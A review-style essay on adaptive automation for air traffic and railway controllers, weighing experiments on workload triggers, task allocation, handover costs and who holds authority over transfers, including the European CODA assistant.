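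The lower EEG index is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same index controlled the aids and measured their success. Hiding aircraft changes what a student looks at, which might alter brain activity without making the work easier. Reaction times are a more independent measure. They were recorded for actions such as opening a menu and confirming a command, and adjusted for the number of aircraft the student had accepted. However, they are weak evidence of whether the students kept aircraft safely apart.

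The experiment also had no group with the aids permanently on. Highlighting the aircraft that is calling would probably help at any time, so the EEG may not have contributed to the shorter reaction times. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent aids could reduce workload too much, but they did not test this.

### Stepping in after poor decisions

IJtsma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tried to prevent workload instead of reacting to it. They started from the observation that air traffic controllers can create work for themselves. A study they cite found that about half of the solutions that followed a short-term conflict alert (a warning that two aircraft will soon be too close) led to further alerts. A decision that creates new conflicts is therefore an early sign of more work.

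Before and after each instruction, their software counted the pairs of aircraft on course to pass within five nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. It also calculated the effects of four alternatives, which were to turn either aircraft left or right. If the participant's choice added more conflicts than the best alternative, the software recorded a "self-complicating" decision. This comparison allowed for situations in which every solution causes a new conflict.

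After one, two or three self-complicating decisions, depending on the condition, the software gave advice on resolving conflicts for 30 seconds. In a fourth condition, it gave no advice. Participants worked under all four conditions and had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, after which the software carried it out. The 18 participants were students and staff with some experience of simulated air traffic control, and the analysis left out two because they performed much worse than the rest. Every run used the same traffic, rotated so that participants would not recognise it.

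Under the strictest rule, support stepped in after one such decision and was active 24% of the time. The median number of short-term conflict alerts was zero, compared with two in each of the other conditions. Participants also gave fewer heading instructions than with manual control. Stepping in after two decisions reduced self-made conflicts compared with manual control, but not alerts. Stepping in after three did not significantly improve any of these measures.

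Workload ratings hardly changed, either minute by minute or on the NASA-TLX. With more frequent support, people reported slightly less mental demand but more effort and frustration. They gave fewer instructions themselves, but accepting and rejecting advice added about as many actions as this saved. They accepted slightly less of the advice as support became more frequent, but still about 85%. Neither the rise in frustration nor the fall in acceptance was statistically significant, so the evidence for them is largely what participants said.

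The participants' comments were fairly consistent. *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2017), the first report on the experiment, describes occasional "fights" between the participants and the automation. Participants sometimes deliberately put two aircraft on a conflicting course to solve a more urgent problem, planning to turn one of them again a little later. The software treated each instruction as final, so it recorded the first half of a two-step plan as a poor decision and offered advice that didn't fit the second half.

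A lower threshold makes this worse because a single misjudged decision is enough to start the advice. A threshold of three gives the participant time to finish the plan, but also to make real mistakes. Better software might wait to see whether the second step follows, but it would lose part of the head start that made the trigger attractive.

IJtsma and colleagues concluded that adaptive support for decisions is problematic unless software gets better at inferring what people intend. They recommend using software to help people combine information, and leaving the decision to them. For example, a display showing which aircraft are on conflicting courses is useful whatever the person plans to do, but advice to make a particular turn helps only if it fits their plan. Someone who accepts that advice also has to rethink the steps that follow. They expect professionals to have more elaborate plans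 than the study's participants, and therefore to find such advice more frustrating.

The argument about the cause of the frustration is convincing, but the experiment did not test support that only gives information. The Toulouse aids gave only information and seem to have helped, although Aricò and colleagues did not report how well the students accepted them. Some of the frustration in Delft may also have come from the 15-second limit. Advice that the software carries out unless people object is more intrusive than advice they can ignore without consequences.

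### How much a meta-analysis supports the choice of trigger

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. Each compared fixed automation or manual control with automation whose level changed during work. The results are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the results were better when the level changed.

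| Outcome | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload (positive means lower) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others |

A g of 0.50 means that the average person with variable automation reported less workload than about 69% of people in the comparison condition, if the ratings follow a normal distribution. That would be a worthwhile effect, but some comparisons were with manual control, and automation can reduce workload compared with manual work even without well-timed changes. The averages also include systems in which the operator changed the level, so they don't isolate the effect of automatic triggers.

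Johnson advises designers to use triggers based on events or the operator's state, explain each change and let people override it quickly. Johnson ranks state-based triggers first, event-based ones second and performance-based ones last, and describes the differences as significant, but gives no effect size or number of studies for any of them and no test result. In the conclusion, Johnson calls for open study-level data so that researchers can analyse such factors, which suggests that the ranking came more from reading the literature than from a calculation.

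The calculation is hard to redo because there is no list of the 35 studies. The reference list has only 22 entries, several of them books and theoretical papers, so at least 13 of the included studies are missing from it. It also gives the wrong co-authors for one of the few experiments that compared two kinds of trigger directly.

In *A comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation*, Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) divided 36 people into three groups, who ran a simulated process plant for four hours, partly in loud noise. The level of automation changed in response to events in one group and to the participant's performance in another, while participants in the third group changed it themselves. None of the three methods led to clearly better performance, but people whose own performance set off the change reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups. Operators who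 know that the software will step in after a mistake may feel watched, and every intervention reminds them that they did badly.

This supports Johnson's preference for event triggers over performance triggers, at least for people's comfort. The evidence from Delft also supports it. However, the performance trigger in the experiment with unmanned vehicles did better than permanent help. None of these experiments compared a state-based trigger with the other kinds, so Johnson's first-place ranking of state-based triggers is the least well supported.

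Comparing types of trigger across studies is difficult because each study also used its own threshold. In Delft, the same trigger was fairly ineffective at one threshold and irritating at another. A performance trigger that activates after every slip could easily do worse than a state trigger that rarely activates, even if performance were the better signal. A fair comparison would set the thresholds so that each trigger gave the same amount of help and only the timing differed.

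## Which tasks to hand over and when to hand them back

A trigger determines when the level of automation changes, but not which tasks the software takes over. A traffic controller handles many trains, and the work on each goes through the same stages. Designers can divide the work by function, giving the software one stage for every train, such as setting the route. They can also divide it by case, giving the software all the stages for some trains and leaving the other trains to the controller.

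### Six trains at a junction

Suppose six trains approach a junction within ten minutes. Four are on time and stay clear of each other. The other two, a late express and a freight train, need the same piece of track. The table gives invented figures for how many seconds a controller would spend on each train without help.

| Trains | Checking | Deciding | Setting the route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
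| Each of the four routine trains | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Each of the two conflicting trains | 30 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| All six together | 120 | 120 | 60 | 300 |

Software that sets every route saves the controller 60 seconds. Software that does all the checking saves 120 seconds, and so does software that handles the four routine trains from start to finish.

The last two arrangements save the same amount of time but leave the controller with different jobs. When the software does the checking, the controller still makes all six decisions and relies on the software's checks. A controller who repeats half of those checks loses half of the saving. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) compares this kind of arrangement to supervising a trainee, where checking a solution can take as long as finding one. When the software handles the routine trains, the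 controller does the whole job for the express and the freight train and can ignore the other four, as long as they stay routine.

Suppose a door fault delays one of the routine trains by three minutes, so that it will reach the junction at the same time as the freight train. Under division by function, the controller clearly has to act, because the controller decides the order of all the trains. Under division by case, the software handles the delayed train and the controller handles the freight train. If both hold their trains, two trains wait when only one needed to. If each leaves the decision to the other, nobody plans the order and one train ends up at a red signal. The interlocking prevents a collision, but aircraft have no such mechanism.

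Designers therefore need a rule for these mixed conflicts. De Rooij describes one from research on air traffic controllers who each follow their own flights through a shared airspace. An algorithm assigns the conflict to the controller who can resolve it with the smallest change to the planned paths. De Rooij doubts that this rule suits a person working with software. People may prefer to resolve all mixed conflicts themselves because the software doesn't take their plans into account. But they know less about the flights they have delegated, so they may take longer. In de Rooij's experiments, the controller kept final responsibility for every flight, including those the software handled.

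The number of pairs that could come into mixed conflict is:

mixed pairs = cases with the software × cases with the person

With four trains on one side and two on the other, eight of the 15 possible pairs have one train on each side. With 20 aircraft split evenly, 100 of the 190 pairs are divided this way. Most of these pairs never come near each other, but it is important to keep any two that might on the same side.

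### Automating one stage at a time

Dividing tasks by function means choosing which stage to automate. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) compared automation of all four stages in a simplified air traffic task. Forty students took part, in five groups of eight. Aircraft moved towards an airport at the centre of a radar screen, and the students had to clear each one before it arrived or collided with another. To clear an aircraft, they opened a radio link and then issued the clearance. They could see only a small part of the screen at a time, through a window that they moved around.

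The students also had to keep a pointer on a separate gauge within its normal range. The software began helping with the aircraft when a student's score on this gauge task fell to one standard deviation below their training average, and stopped when the score rose to one standard deviation above it. In each of four groups, the software helped with one stage, and the fifth group worked entirely by hand. Every student completed two 20-minute trials.

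| Stage automated | What the software did | Aircraft cleared with help | Gauge score with help | Rated time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Moved the window and found aircraft | No clear advantage | Higher than for analysing | Lowest |
| Analysing | Listed all aircraft with speed, distance and collision risk | No clear advantage | Lower than for acquiring and acting | Higher than for acquiring |
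| Deciding | Listed the aircraft in order of priority | No clear advantage | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Acting | Issued the clearance once the link was open | Highest, but only marginally significant | Higher than for analysing | Higher than for acquiring |

The pattern probably arose because help with acquiring and acting removed work without adding any. The students no longer had to search for aircraft, or they had one fewer click to make. But help with analysing and deciding came as a table of flight data, which they had to read. Kaber and colleagues suggest that the table held the students' attention while they tried to work out the best order.

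The group with help in analysing had a lower gauge score with the help than without it. The rule removed the help only after the score had recovered, so help that kept the score down tended to stay on. This group switched between having help and not having it significantly less often than the group with help in acting. A threshold rule therefore needs a way to end help that isn't working.

Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to changing automation of acquiring and acting than of analysing and deciding. Their evidence on deciding is thin. They had expected the scheme to manage workload less well for deciding than for acquiring, but found no significant difference in the number of switches or the time spent with help. The comparison was also uneven, because the groups with help in analysing and deciding had six aircraft on the screen at a time and the groups with help in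 acquiring and acting had five. The researchers chose these numbers to equalise workload, using ratings from four pilot participants.

The gauge was also a poor test of help presented in a table, because reading a table and watching a gauge both require the eyes. The gauge score would drop even if the table made the thinking easier. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups with help and the group without it.

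Help with decisions looked more useful in an earlier experiment that Kaber and colleagues describe. In 1997, Hilburn and colleagues had experienced air traffic controllers handle simulated arrivals with an aid that predicted conflicts and advised how to resolve them. Mental workload increased least when the aid came on only in heavy traffic, rather than staying on or off throughout. Professionals may need less effort to judge advice than students who have just learned the task, but these controllers also had a more capable aid.

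One result supports automating action. In the second trial, students whose software sometimes issued the clearances did better, even during their manual minutes, than students who never had help. Perhaps the periods of help let them get ahead or find a better way of working. On a railway, however, setting the route may be the smallest part of the job. In the six-train example it takes 60 of the 300 seconds, and automating it doesn't help with the decision about the express and the freight train.

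### Giving whole flights to the software

Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre manages traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. According to de Rooij, it is developing an airspace in which software handles simple, routine flights completely and air traffic controllers keep the complex ones. De Rooij's dissertation at Delft University of Technology studied how to choose which flights to give the software, mostly in experiments with professional controllers from Maastricht.

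In the first experiment, the controllers chose which flights to delegate and mostly ignored the display's suggestions. Most rejected a geographical split, in which the software would handle everything in one sector and the controller everything in another. They preferred to divide flights by how the flights interacted. This requires a way to judge the complexity of a single flight, but existing measures mostly describe a whole sector.

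De Rooij next used simplified still pictures of traffic to try to find out which conflicts demand the most thought. This proved difficult because experienced controllers skip steps and do several at once. In a more direct experiment, controllers rated the complexity of a single flight added to a snapshot of real traffic. Their ratings differed but reliably identified the simplest and the most complex flights, so a control centre may not need separate rules for each controller. A flight was complex mainly because it might come close to others.

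The last and most realistic experiment compared allocating flights by their interactions with other flights to allocating them by traffic stream. Controllers preferred allocation by interaction, which was also slightly more efficient. De Rooij also found that the software should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and should follow the same agreements with neighbouring centres. Otherwise, the software and controllers handle similar flights differently and create mixed conflicts.

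These results support allocation by interaction, but the experiments left out many of the difficulties of real traffic. The software never failed, aircraft followed every instruction, and the weather did not change. In practice, a simple flight can become complex when a storm forces it off its route. If it then passes to the controller, they receive an unfamiliar flight just as it becomes a problem. De Rooij wants controllers to already know any flight they may have to act on, but allocation by interaction achieves this only for interactions that the software can predict.

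Better data should help with that. In 2024, about 130 of the roughly 5,500 daily flights at Maastricht had a data connection that can send the aircraft's own predicted path to the ground. The dissertation reports that 800 are expected to have one in 2026.

De Rooij presents division by case mainly as a way to increase automation over the years. It avoids half-automated arrangements in which a person has to check the software's work on every flight. The experiments compared ways of choosing flights and did not test division by function, so the support for this advantage comes from argument and earlier research.

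The same method could also adjust workload during a shift, with the software taking more of the simple flights at peaks and fewer in quiet periods. But because controllers keep the difficult flights, their workload falls by less than the share of flights the software takes. In the railway example, the software takes two-thirds of the trains but only 40% of the work. On a quiet night there may be no difficult flights, leaving the controller with nothing to do unless the software hands back some of the simple ones.

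### Manual work as a remedy for underload

Returning work to operators could have a lasting benefit if they keep monitoring better after the software takes over again. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). In three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while software handled the engine gauges. The software occasionally failed to correct a fault, and participants were supposed to notice.

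Everyone in one group took over the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Participants in a second group did so only if they had been missing too many failures. The gauges stayed automated throughout for the other participants. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten manual minutes, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than the other participants, although the software was back in control of the gauges.

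The first group shows that a fixed schedule can work even when nobody measures workload or attention. A control room could try this cheaply, and Bainbridge recommended something similar when she proposed a short period of manual control in every shift.

The improvement may have occurred because ten minutes of manual work restored the participants' attention. In that case, the benefit should wear off and the control room should repeat the exercise. Or the participants may have learned what a fault looks like, which would help a newcomer more than a controller with ten years' experience. They may also have come to trust the software less after doing its job. An experimenter could separate these explanations by repeating the test with professionals and following them for several hours.

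Which work the software hands back probably also matters. A controller who gets paperwork on a quiet night is busier but learns nothing about the trains. Routing some trains by hand gives the controller a reason to look at the part of the area those trains run through, but not the rest. Someone who routes only branch-line trains all night may still know little about the main line, so the software should hand back trains from different parts of the area in turn.

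### Lowering automation when vigilance falls

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) tested a system that handed work back to air traffic controllers based on their brain activity. Fourteen professional controllers from Italy each managed simulated arrivals and departures at Munich in two 45-minute scenarios. In one, automation stayed at a high level, with software doing nearly everything. In the other, the system estimated the controller's vigilance from EEG and reset the automation level every five minutes, to low if vigilance had mostly been low and to high if it had mostly been high.

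At the low level, controllers had to accept each aircraft by hand and resolve predicted conflicts themselves. The display highlighted these conflicts, along with aircraft the controller had not looked at for some time. The sector was also larger, and questions about the traffic appeared on the screen.

| Measure | Fixed high automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score (low is near 0, high near 1) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
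| Share of time with low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in vigilance from the first to the last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Overall workload rating (NASA-TLX) | 38 | 43 |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant, but the difference in rated workload was not. The researchers did not test the difference in the third row. With adaptive automation, the controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner.

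The vigilance score is not fully independent of the changes in automation level. To calibrate it, the researchers recorded each controller for 15 minutes and treated the first five as high vigilance and the last five as low. During the first five minutes, they asked two questions about the traffic to keep the controller alert, so the system may have learned to recognise the brain activity of someone answering questions. Questions also appeared at the low level of automation, so the score could have risen there even if the controllers paid no more attention to the traffic. Controllers may also have looked at new aircraft more quickly at the low level because they had to accept each one by hand.

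Di Flumeri and colleagues could not measure whether the controllers performed better, because at the high level the software left them almost nothing to do. They also acknowledge that they did not compare their system with one that changed the level at random times, though they expect random changes to help less. The 1996 experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because manual work at a fixed time improved monitoring.

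The trial also raises a safety question, because a system that returns work when vigilance is low gives it to people when they are least fit to handle it. The work may wake up a bored controller, but an exhausted one needs a break. A system that forecasts drops in vigilance could avoid part of the problem by returning work before they happen, for instance after half an hour of light traffic.

### The cost of each transfer

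When control passes between a person and software, the person has to find out what has changed. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, looked for signs of this extra work in three experiments with 40 participants each, most of them military officers. They used a NASA simulation in which a person keeps a target centred with a joystick, monitors gauges, answers radio calls and manages fuel. In the first experiment, participants did everything by hand. In the second, the software did the tracking in one of two ten-minute runs. Only the third experiment switched the tracking between manual and automatic during a run, every five minutes for 20 minutes.

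In the third experiment, automatic tracking reduced workload as intended. Ratings averaged 37% with it and 51% without it, and performance was slightly better with it. But participants' pupils were wider just after a change than just before it, a sign of greater mental effort. The difference was significant when Rowan compared the 5, 15 or 30 seconds on either side of the change, but not for 60 seconds or more. Rowan concludes that a change can increase workload for up to 30 seconds.

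That figure is rough, because a strong ten-second reaction could raise a 30-second average, and a weak one could last longer without showing up. In each run, at least one of the three changes also came with a change in the amount of other work. Performance did not change significantly around the transfers, although the simulation calculated scores only every five seconds and may have missed brief lapses.

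Even so, the extra effort would add up if control changed often. In the earlier 20-minute example, a single threshold produced ten switches, which at 30 seconds each would add five minutes of extra effort. Taking over trains probably takes more effort than taking over a joystick, because a person can see at a glance where the target is, but a controller has to work out where each train is going, how late it is and which others it will meet.

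Handing over a task can also cause problems when an action is unfinished. Suppose the software is holding a freight train so that an express can pass, and returns the freight train to the controller two minutes before the express arrives. The controller sees a train standing at a red signal for no obvious reason, and may send it on and delay the express, or leave it standing on the assumption that the software will release it. The same can happen when a controller hands a task to the software after promising a driver a particular platform by telephone, because the software has no record of the promise.

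Whether a transfer is worthwhile depends on how much work remains:

net saving = work the software does − cost of handing over − cost of taking back

The four routine trains in the example require 120 seconds of work. Suppose the controller needs 5 seconds to hand over each train and 15 seconds to take it back. If the software keeps all four until they leave the area, the controller saves 100 seconds. If it returns them when half the work is done, it saves the controller 60 seconds of work, but the transfers take 80, so the controller spends 20 seconds more than without help.

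The software should therefore usually finish handling the trains it has started, and the controller should regain control by taking new trains as they enter the area. This is an advantage of division by case. Under division by function, a change in who sets the routes affects every train at once, including those in the middle of a manoeuvre. Waiting for new trains makes the handover slow, which is acceptable on a quiet night but not when the software is failing.

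Finally, people may not notice a change between manual and automatic control. In Rowan's second experiment, six of the first seven participants did not realise that the tracking was automatic in one of their runs. They kept moving the joystick for the whole ten minutes, although it had no effect. The display had four visual signs of the automatic mode, the target circle was a lighter blue, and a different tone had sounded at the start. After Rowan began telling participants in advance that they would experience both modes, the problem did not recur in that experiment. In the third experiment, 15 of the 40 participants, given the same warning, still did not notice immediately when the tracking was or became automatic.

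These people did unnecessary work, which is fairly harmless. The opposite mistake, believing that the software is still in control when it isn't, could leave a train or an aircraft with nobody looking after it. This mistake is harder to avoid when work is divided by case, because each train has its own mode. Maastricht's radar screens use colour to show who controls a flight, with green for the controller's own flights and blue for a colleague's flights in the same area. Colour alone may not be enough, since Rowan's participants missed a change of colour along with several other signs. A system could require the controller to confirm each train before the software gives up control of it. That would prevent trains from being left with nobody in control, but it would give the controller another task during a disruption.

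## Whether the operator or the system makes the change

A traffic controller who sees a busy period coming can hand some trains to the software in advance. Once the busy period has started, choosing which trains to hand over is one more task. If the software makes the change itself, the controller avoids that task but then has to keep track of which trains it has taken over.

An invented example shows why people put off delegating. During a disruption, a controller receives 75 seconds of work each minute and can do 60. Choosing six trains and handing them over to the software takes 40 seconds, and the software then saves the controller 20 seconds a minute. The controller recovers the 40 seconds after two minutes, so the handover is clearly worth making in a ten-minute disruption. But during those 40 seconds the controller does nothing for the trains already waiting, and few people reorganise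 their work when something urgent needs their attention.

The operator and the system can also share the authority to make the change. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, call an arrangement hybrid when either one can change who does what, under defined constraints. These constraints mostly concern what the system may do before the operator has responded.

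### Suggestion, consent, veto and notification

| Arrangement | What the software does | If the controller doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Operator delegates | Waits for an instruction | The controller keeps the trains |
| Suggest | Points out trains it could take, and leaves the transfer to the controller | The controller keeps the trains |
| Ask consent | Prepares the transfer and makes it on approval | The controller keeps the trains |
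| Act unless vetoed | Announces the transfer and makes it after a delay | The software takes the trains |
| Act and inform | Makes the transfer and then announces it | The software already has the trains |

The last column matters most during overload, when controllers are least likely to respond. Software that needs consent gives no help to a controller who does not respond, whereas software that acts unless vetoed does. However, the controller may never have seen the announcement.

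A veto also saves less work than it seems to. Suppose the software proposes 20 transfers during a disruption, two of them mistaken, and the controller needs 6 seconds to check each one and 2 seconds to respond. If each transfer needs consent, the controller spends 160 seconds. With a veto, the controller still checks all 20 but responds only to the two mistakes, which takes 124 seconds. The controller saves much more time only by not checking the proposals, and then both mistakes go through.

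Asking for consent and acting unless vetoed resemble levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But authority over a transfer is separate from authority over the work itself. A railway could require consent before the software takes over a train, then let it route that train without further consent. In the Delft trial, by contrast, the software switched on its own support without consent, but participants could reject each piece of advice.

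*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assistant for Sweden, which expects more air traffic and a staff shortage. The assistant would carry out some tasks autonomously while coordinating with air traffic controllers and informing them, which is close to the last row of the table. Informing people afterwards is reasonable when a mistake is easy to correct, such as a reminder sent too early, but it is a poor choice for a promise to a pilot or a route that the next train needs.

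A controller could also consent in advance. At the start of a shift, they might tell the software to take over the branch-line trains whenever more than eight trains are late. Making that decision takes little effort on a quiet morning, and the controller will know why the software has taken over. The weakness, as with any event trigger, is that the controller has to foresee the conditions.

### Who should start the transfer: the Lingnan experiment

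An experiment led by Lingnan University in Hong Kong and published in 2026 compared the two ends of this range. Jie Xu and colleagues had 92 students do three tasks at once in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA simulation similar to the one in Rowan's experiments. The students kept a target centred with a joystick, monitored a system and managed resources.

The first round measured how participants coped without help. When the workload surged, tracking accuracy fell from 76% to 55%, while performance on the other two tasks hardly changed. The researchers concluded that people under pressure prioritize tasks that call for separate responses over a task that needs continuous attention. A traffic controller who answers every call but stops looking ahead at the rest of the area is prioritizing in the same way.

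In the second round, some students decided when to give tasks to the software and when to take them back. For the others, the software detected changes in workload and took over or returned tasks automatically. The researchers call this second arrangement "shared authority", although the software started the transfers.

| Situation | Which arrangement did better |
|---|---|
| Workload surges | Software starts the transfer, mainly because it helped with tracking |
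| Workload falls again | Student starts the transfer |
| Fatigue late in the experiment | Student starts the transfer (less fatigue) |

The researchers attribute the second result to the time a student needs to catch up on a task when the software returns it. A student who chooses when to take the task back can check its state first. This fits the lumberjack effect and the extra effort that Rowan measured after transfers. Xu suggests that the fatigue arises because people who don't control the transfers have the extra work of monitoring the software and anticipating its next move.

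That explanation is plausible, but the amount of automation could also account for the result. Software that responds to every surge may take over more often, or for longer, than students would choose, and the extra time spent watching may itself tire them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could record when each student in the first group transfers a task, then impose the same transfers at the same times on a student in another group. Both students would get the same help, but only one would have chosen it.

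The university's summary doesn't give the size of the differences in the second round, so a designer can't weigh the gain at the peak against the loss afterwards. Surges are also easier to detect in a laboratory task than in a control room, where false alerts would cause unnecessary transfers.

Sauer, Kao and Wastell's 2012 experiment with a simulated process plant qualifies the finding on fatigue. People felt worse when their own performance triggered the change, but not when events did, although the system made the change in both cases. Operators can see an event and expect the system to respond to it, but it is much harder for them to anticipate a response to their own reaction times or to an estimate of their workload. Being able to predict a change may therefore matter more to operators than making it themselves, though neither experiment tested this directly.

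One compromise is to let the software start helping when workload rises and let the operator decide when the help ends. The Lingnan results suggest this combination, although the researchers did not test it. It would give operators time to look at a task before taking it back. But it would do little against underload, because a comfortable operator may never take the work back. At Infrabel, traffic controllers tend to switch to automatic route setting when it is quiet, which leaves them with even less to do. The software would at least need to suggest that the operator take the work back after a long quiet spell.

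### CODA, an assistant for air traffic controllers

Most experiments test one part of the adjustment loop. The European project CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant) tried to build the whole loop for en-route air traffic controllers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's research programme on air traffic management, says the project ran from September 2023 to February 2026 with nine partners and a budget of about €2.15 million. It describes an original plan in which the assistant could raise the level of automation, switch on additional AI tools or request that a sector be split.

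The assistant starts with a forecast. The project tried two AI-based ways of predicting an air traffic controller's next tasks, and built a psychological model to predict workload, fatigue, stress and attention, according to CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out*. It also measures the person's current state. The equipment in CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) includes an EEG headset and a sensor for skin conductance. From the forecast and the measurements, the software selects one of three modes:

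- In Manual mode, the assistant monitors and informs, and the air traffic controller does or allocates all the tasks.
- In Proactive-Light mode, it recommends taking over particular tasks and waits for approval.
- In Proactive-Strong mode, it announces that it is taking over particular tasks, and the air traffic controller can veto this within a short time.

Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes as a compromise. Air traffic controllers might confuse the modes if there were more, and the design could not distinguish between asking and acting if there were only two.

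The assistant may take only non-critical tasks, such as a routine change of transponder code (the number that identifies an aircraft on radar), a standard arrival route or a reminder to pass on weather information. A task qualifies if it has no direct effect on the separation between aircraft, its consequences are limited, it stays visible and reversible, and the situation around it is unambiguous. The same instruction can therefore qualify at one moment and not at another. For example, a speed change qualifies when it smooths the flow of traffic but not when it keeps two aircraft apart. Any flight in a detected or suspected conflict stays with the air traffic controller.

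These limits are sensible, but they restrict how much the assistant can help when traffic peaks. As traffic grows, more flights are likely to be close to one another, so the assistant can take on a smaller share of the work. The air traffic controller still has to resolve the conflicts, which de Rooij's studies suggest are the main source of complexity.

### How CODA selects a mode

The software rates three things as low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3): traffic, tasks and mental state. For mental state, a high rating means that the person has little reserve and may need support. Each gets one rating for the present and one for the near future, which the software combines:

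score = (weight of the present × current rating) + (weight of the future × predicted rating)

The two weights add up to 1. The highest of the three scores determines the mode. To prevent rapid switching, the mode has separate thresholds for raising and lowering it, and the condition has to last for a minimum time.

Veyrié and colleagues give no values for the weights or thresholds. In the following invented example, both weights are 0.5. The assistant enters Proactive-Light when the score rises to 2 and leaves it when the score falls to 1.5. It enters Proactive-Strong when the score rises to 2.5 and leaves it when the score falls to 2. Each situation lasts long enough to meet the minimum time.

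| Time | Traffic: now, predicted | Tasks: now, predicted | Mental state: now, predicted | Highest score | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | Manual |
| 8:10 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2.0 | Proactive-Light |
| 8:20 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 3.0 | Proactive-Strong |
| 8:30 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | No reliable estimate | 2.5 | Proactive-Light |
| 8:40 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.5 | Manual |

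At 8:10 traffic is still light, but the forecast prompts the assistant to start making proposals. The air traffic controller has time to read them, which is a good reason to combine a forecast with the controller's consent. By 8:20 the peak has arrived, and the assistant takes over tasks unless the controller objects.

At 8:30 the headset stops giving a reliable estimate. Proactive-Strong requires one, so the assistant goes back to asking for approval even though traffic is still heavy. This cautious rule stops the software from acting alone on poor information, but it also means a loose electrode can give an air traffic controller more prompts to answer during a peak.

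Two details of the published rules need correcting before anyone uses them. One listed transition moves the assistant from Proactive-Light to Manual when the mental-state estimate fails, but Veyrié and colleagues write elsewhere that traffic and tasks alone can justify Proactive-Light. If a developer followed the list literally, the air traffic controller at 8:30 would lose all help, at least until the score had again stayed high for the minimum time.

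The more serious problem is that the assistant can take work away from an operator who already has too little. The mental-state rating can reflect fatigue or drowsiness as well as workload. On a quiet night, a drowsy air traffic controller with hardly any traffic could score 1 for traffic, 1 for tasks and 3 for mental state. The highest score is 3, so the formula selects Proactive-Strong and the assistant takes over work. Di Flumeri and colleagues' system instead returned work to the operator when vigilance was low.

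Veyrié and colleagues write that mental state should support a higher mode only when traffic or tasks also indicate demand, but their formula doesn't contain that condition. Adding it would be easy and would stop the assistant from making underload worse. The assistant still couldn't relieve underload, because the three modes differ only in how readily the software takes tasks.

To make the rules easier to inspect, the researchers also trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the ratings. Six ratings with three possible values each give 3⁶, or 729, combinations, too many to review one by one. Limiting the tree to four questions in a row leaves at most 16 end points, each of which raises, lowers or keeps the level of automation. The questions that lead to a change also explain it, for example that the assistant raised the level because it predicted heavy traffic.

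The project collected 215 judgements of what the assistant should do in a given situation, to see whether people would agree with such rules. The respondents included project partners, students and expert air traffic controllers, so agreement among them would not show that the profession accepts the rules. Veyrié and colleagues treat the judgements as preliminary input for the design.

### Authority on the screen

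The display shows who is responsible for each task in two columns, one for the air traffic controller and one for CODA. When responsibility changes, the card for that flight or task moves to the other column. In Proactive-Light, the card waits between the columns until the controller approves or rejects the transfer. A timeline shows when tasks are due. Short messages explain what has changed, which flight it affects, why CODA is acting now, what will happen next and what the controller can do about it.

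Three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024 helped shape this design. The participants outside the research team were eight experienced air traffic control instructors, three student air traffic controllers and two engineering students. The most specific demands came from the last workshop, in which only two instructors took part. Those demands are useful design advice, but they are weak evidence of what the profession wants.

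Their clearest objection was to the prototype's 5-second veto window, which they considered much too short. They said that 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. A simple calculation supports them. If an air traffic controller looks at the assistant's display every 20 seconds, they will look during a 5-second window that opens at a random moment only 25% of the time, compared with 75% for a 15-second window. When traffic is heavy and the looks are a minute apart, they will look during even the 15-second window only 25% of the time. Proactive-Strong is meant for these busy periods, when controllers are most likely to miss the chance to veto. A sound would attract their attention, but it would also interrupt their work.

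The instructors' other suggestion, which may be more useful, was to let them reclaim a task at any time until CODA starts to carry it out. Noticing a transfer within seconds then matters much less, provided that CODA leaves some time between taking a task and acting on it. Once CODA has acted, the air traffic controller has to correct the result through normal procedures.

The instructors also wanted five or six minutes' notice of mode changes, because these changes affect their plans. They preferred a single alert such as "FATIGUE", with details available on request, to a continuous display of their own mental state. They did not want to lose time checking the assistant, and they advised using it in moderation so that people keep their skills.

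An earlier version of the design gave air traffic controllers less authority. In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues assumed for the time being that controllers could not override the system. Three former controllers who discussed the concept with the researchers warned that no two situations are the same and that the assistant must not interfere with a person's plan. The trouble in Delft, where software mistook the first half of a two-step plan for an error, is an example of this problem. The former controllers also said that some stress makes controllers more efficient, so detecting stress is not in itself a reason to step in.

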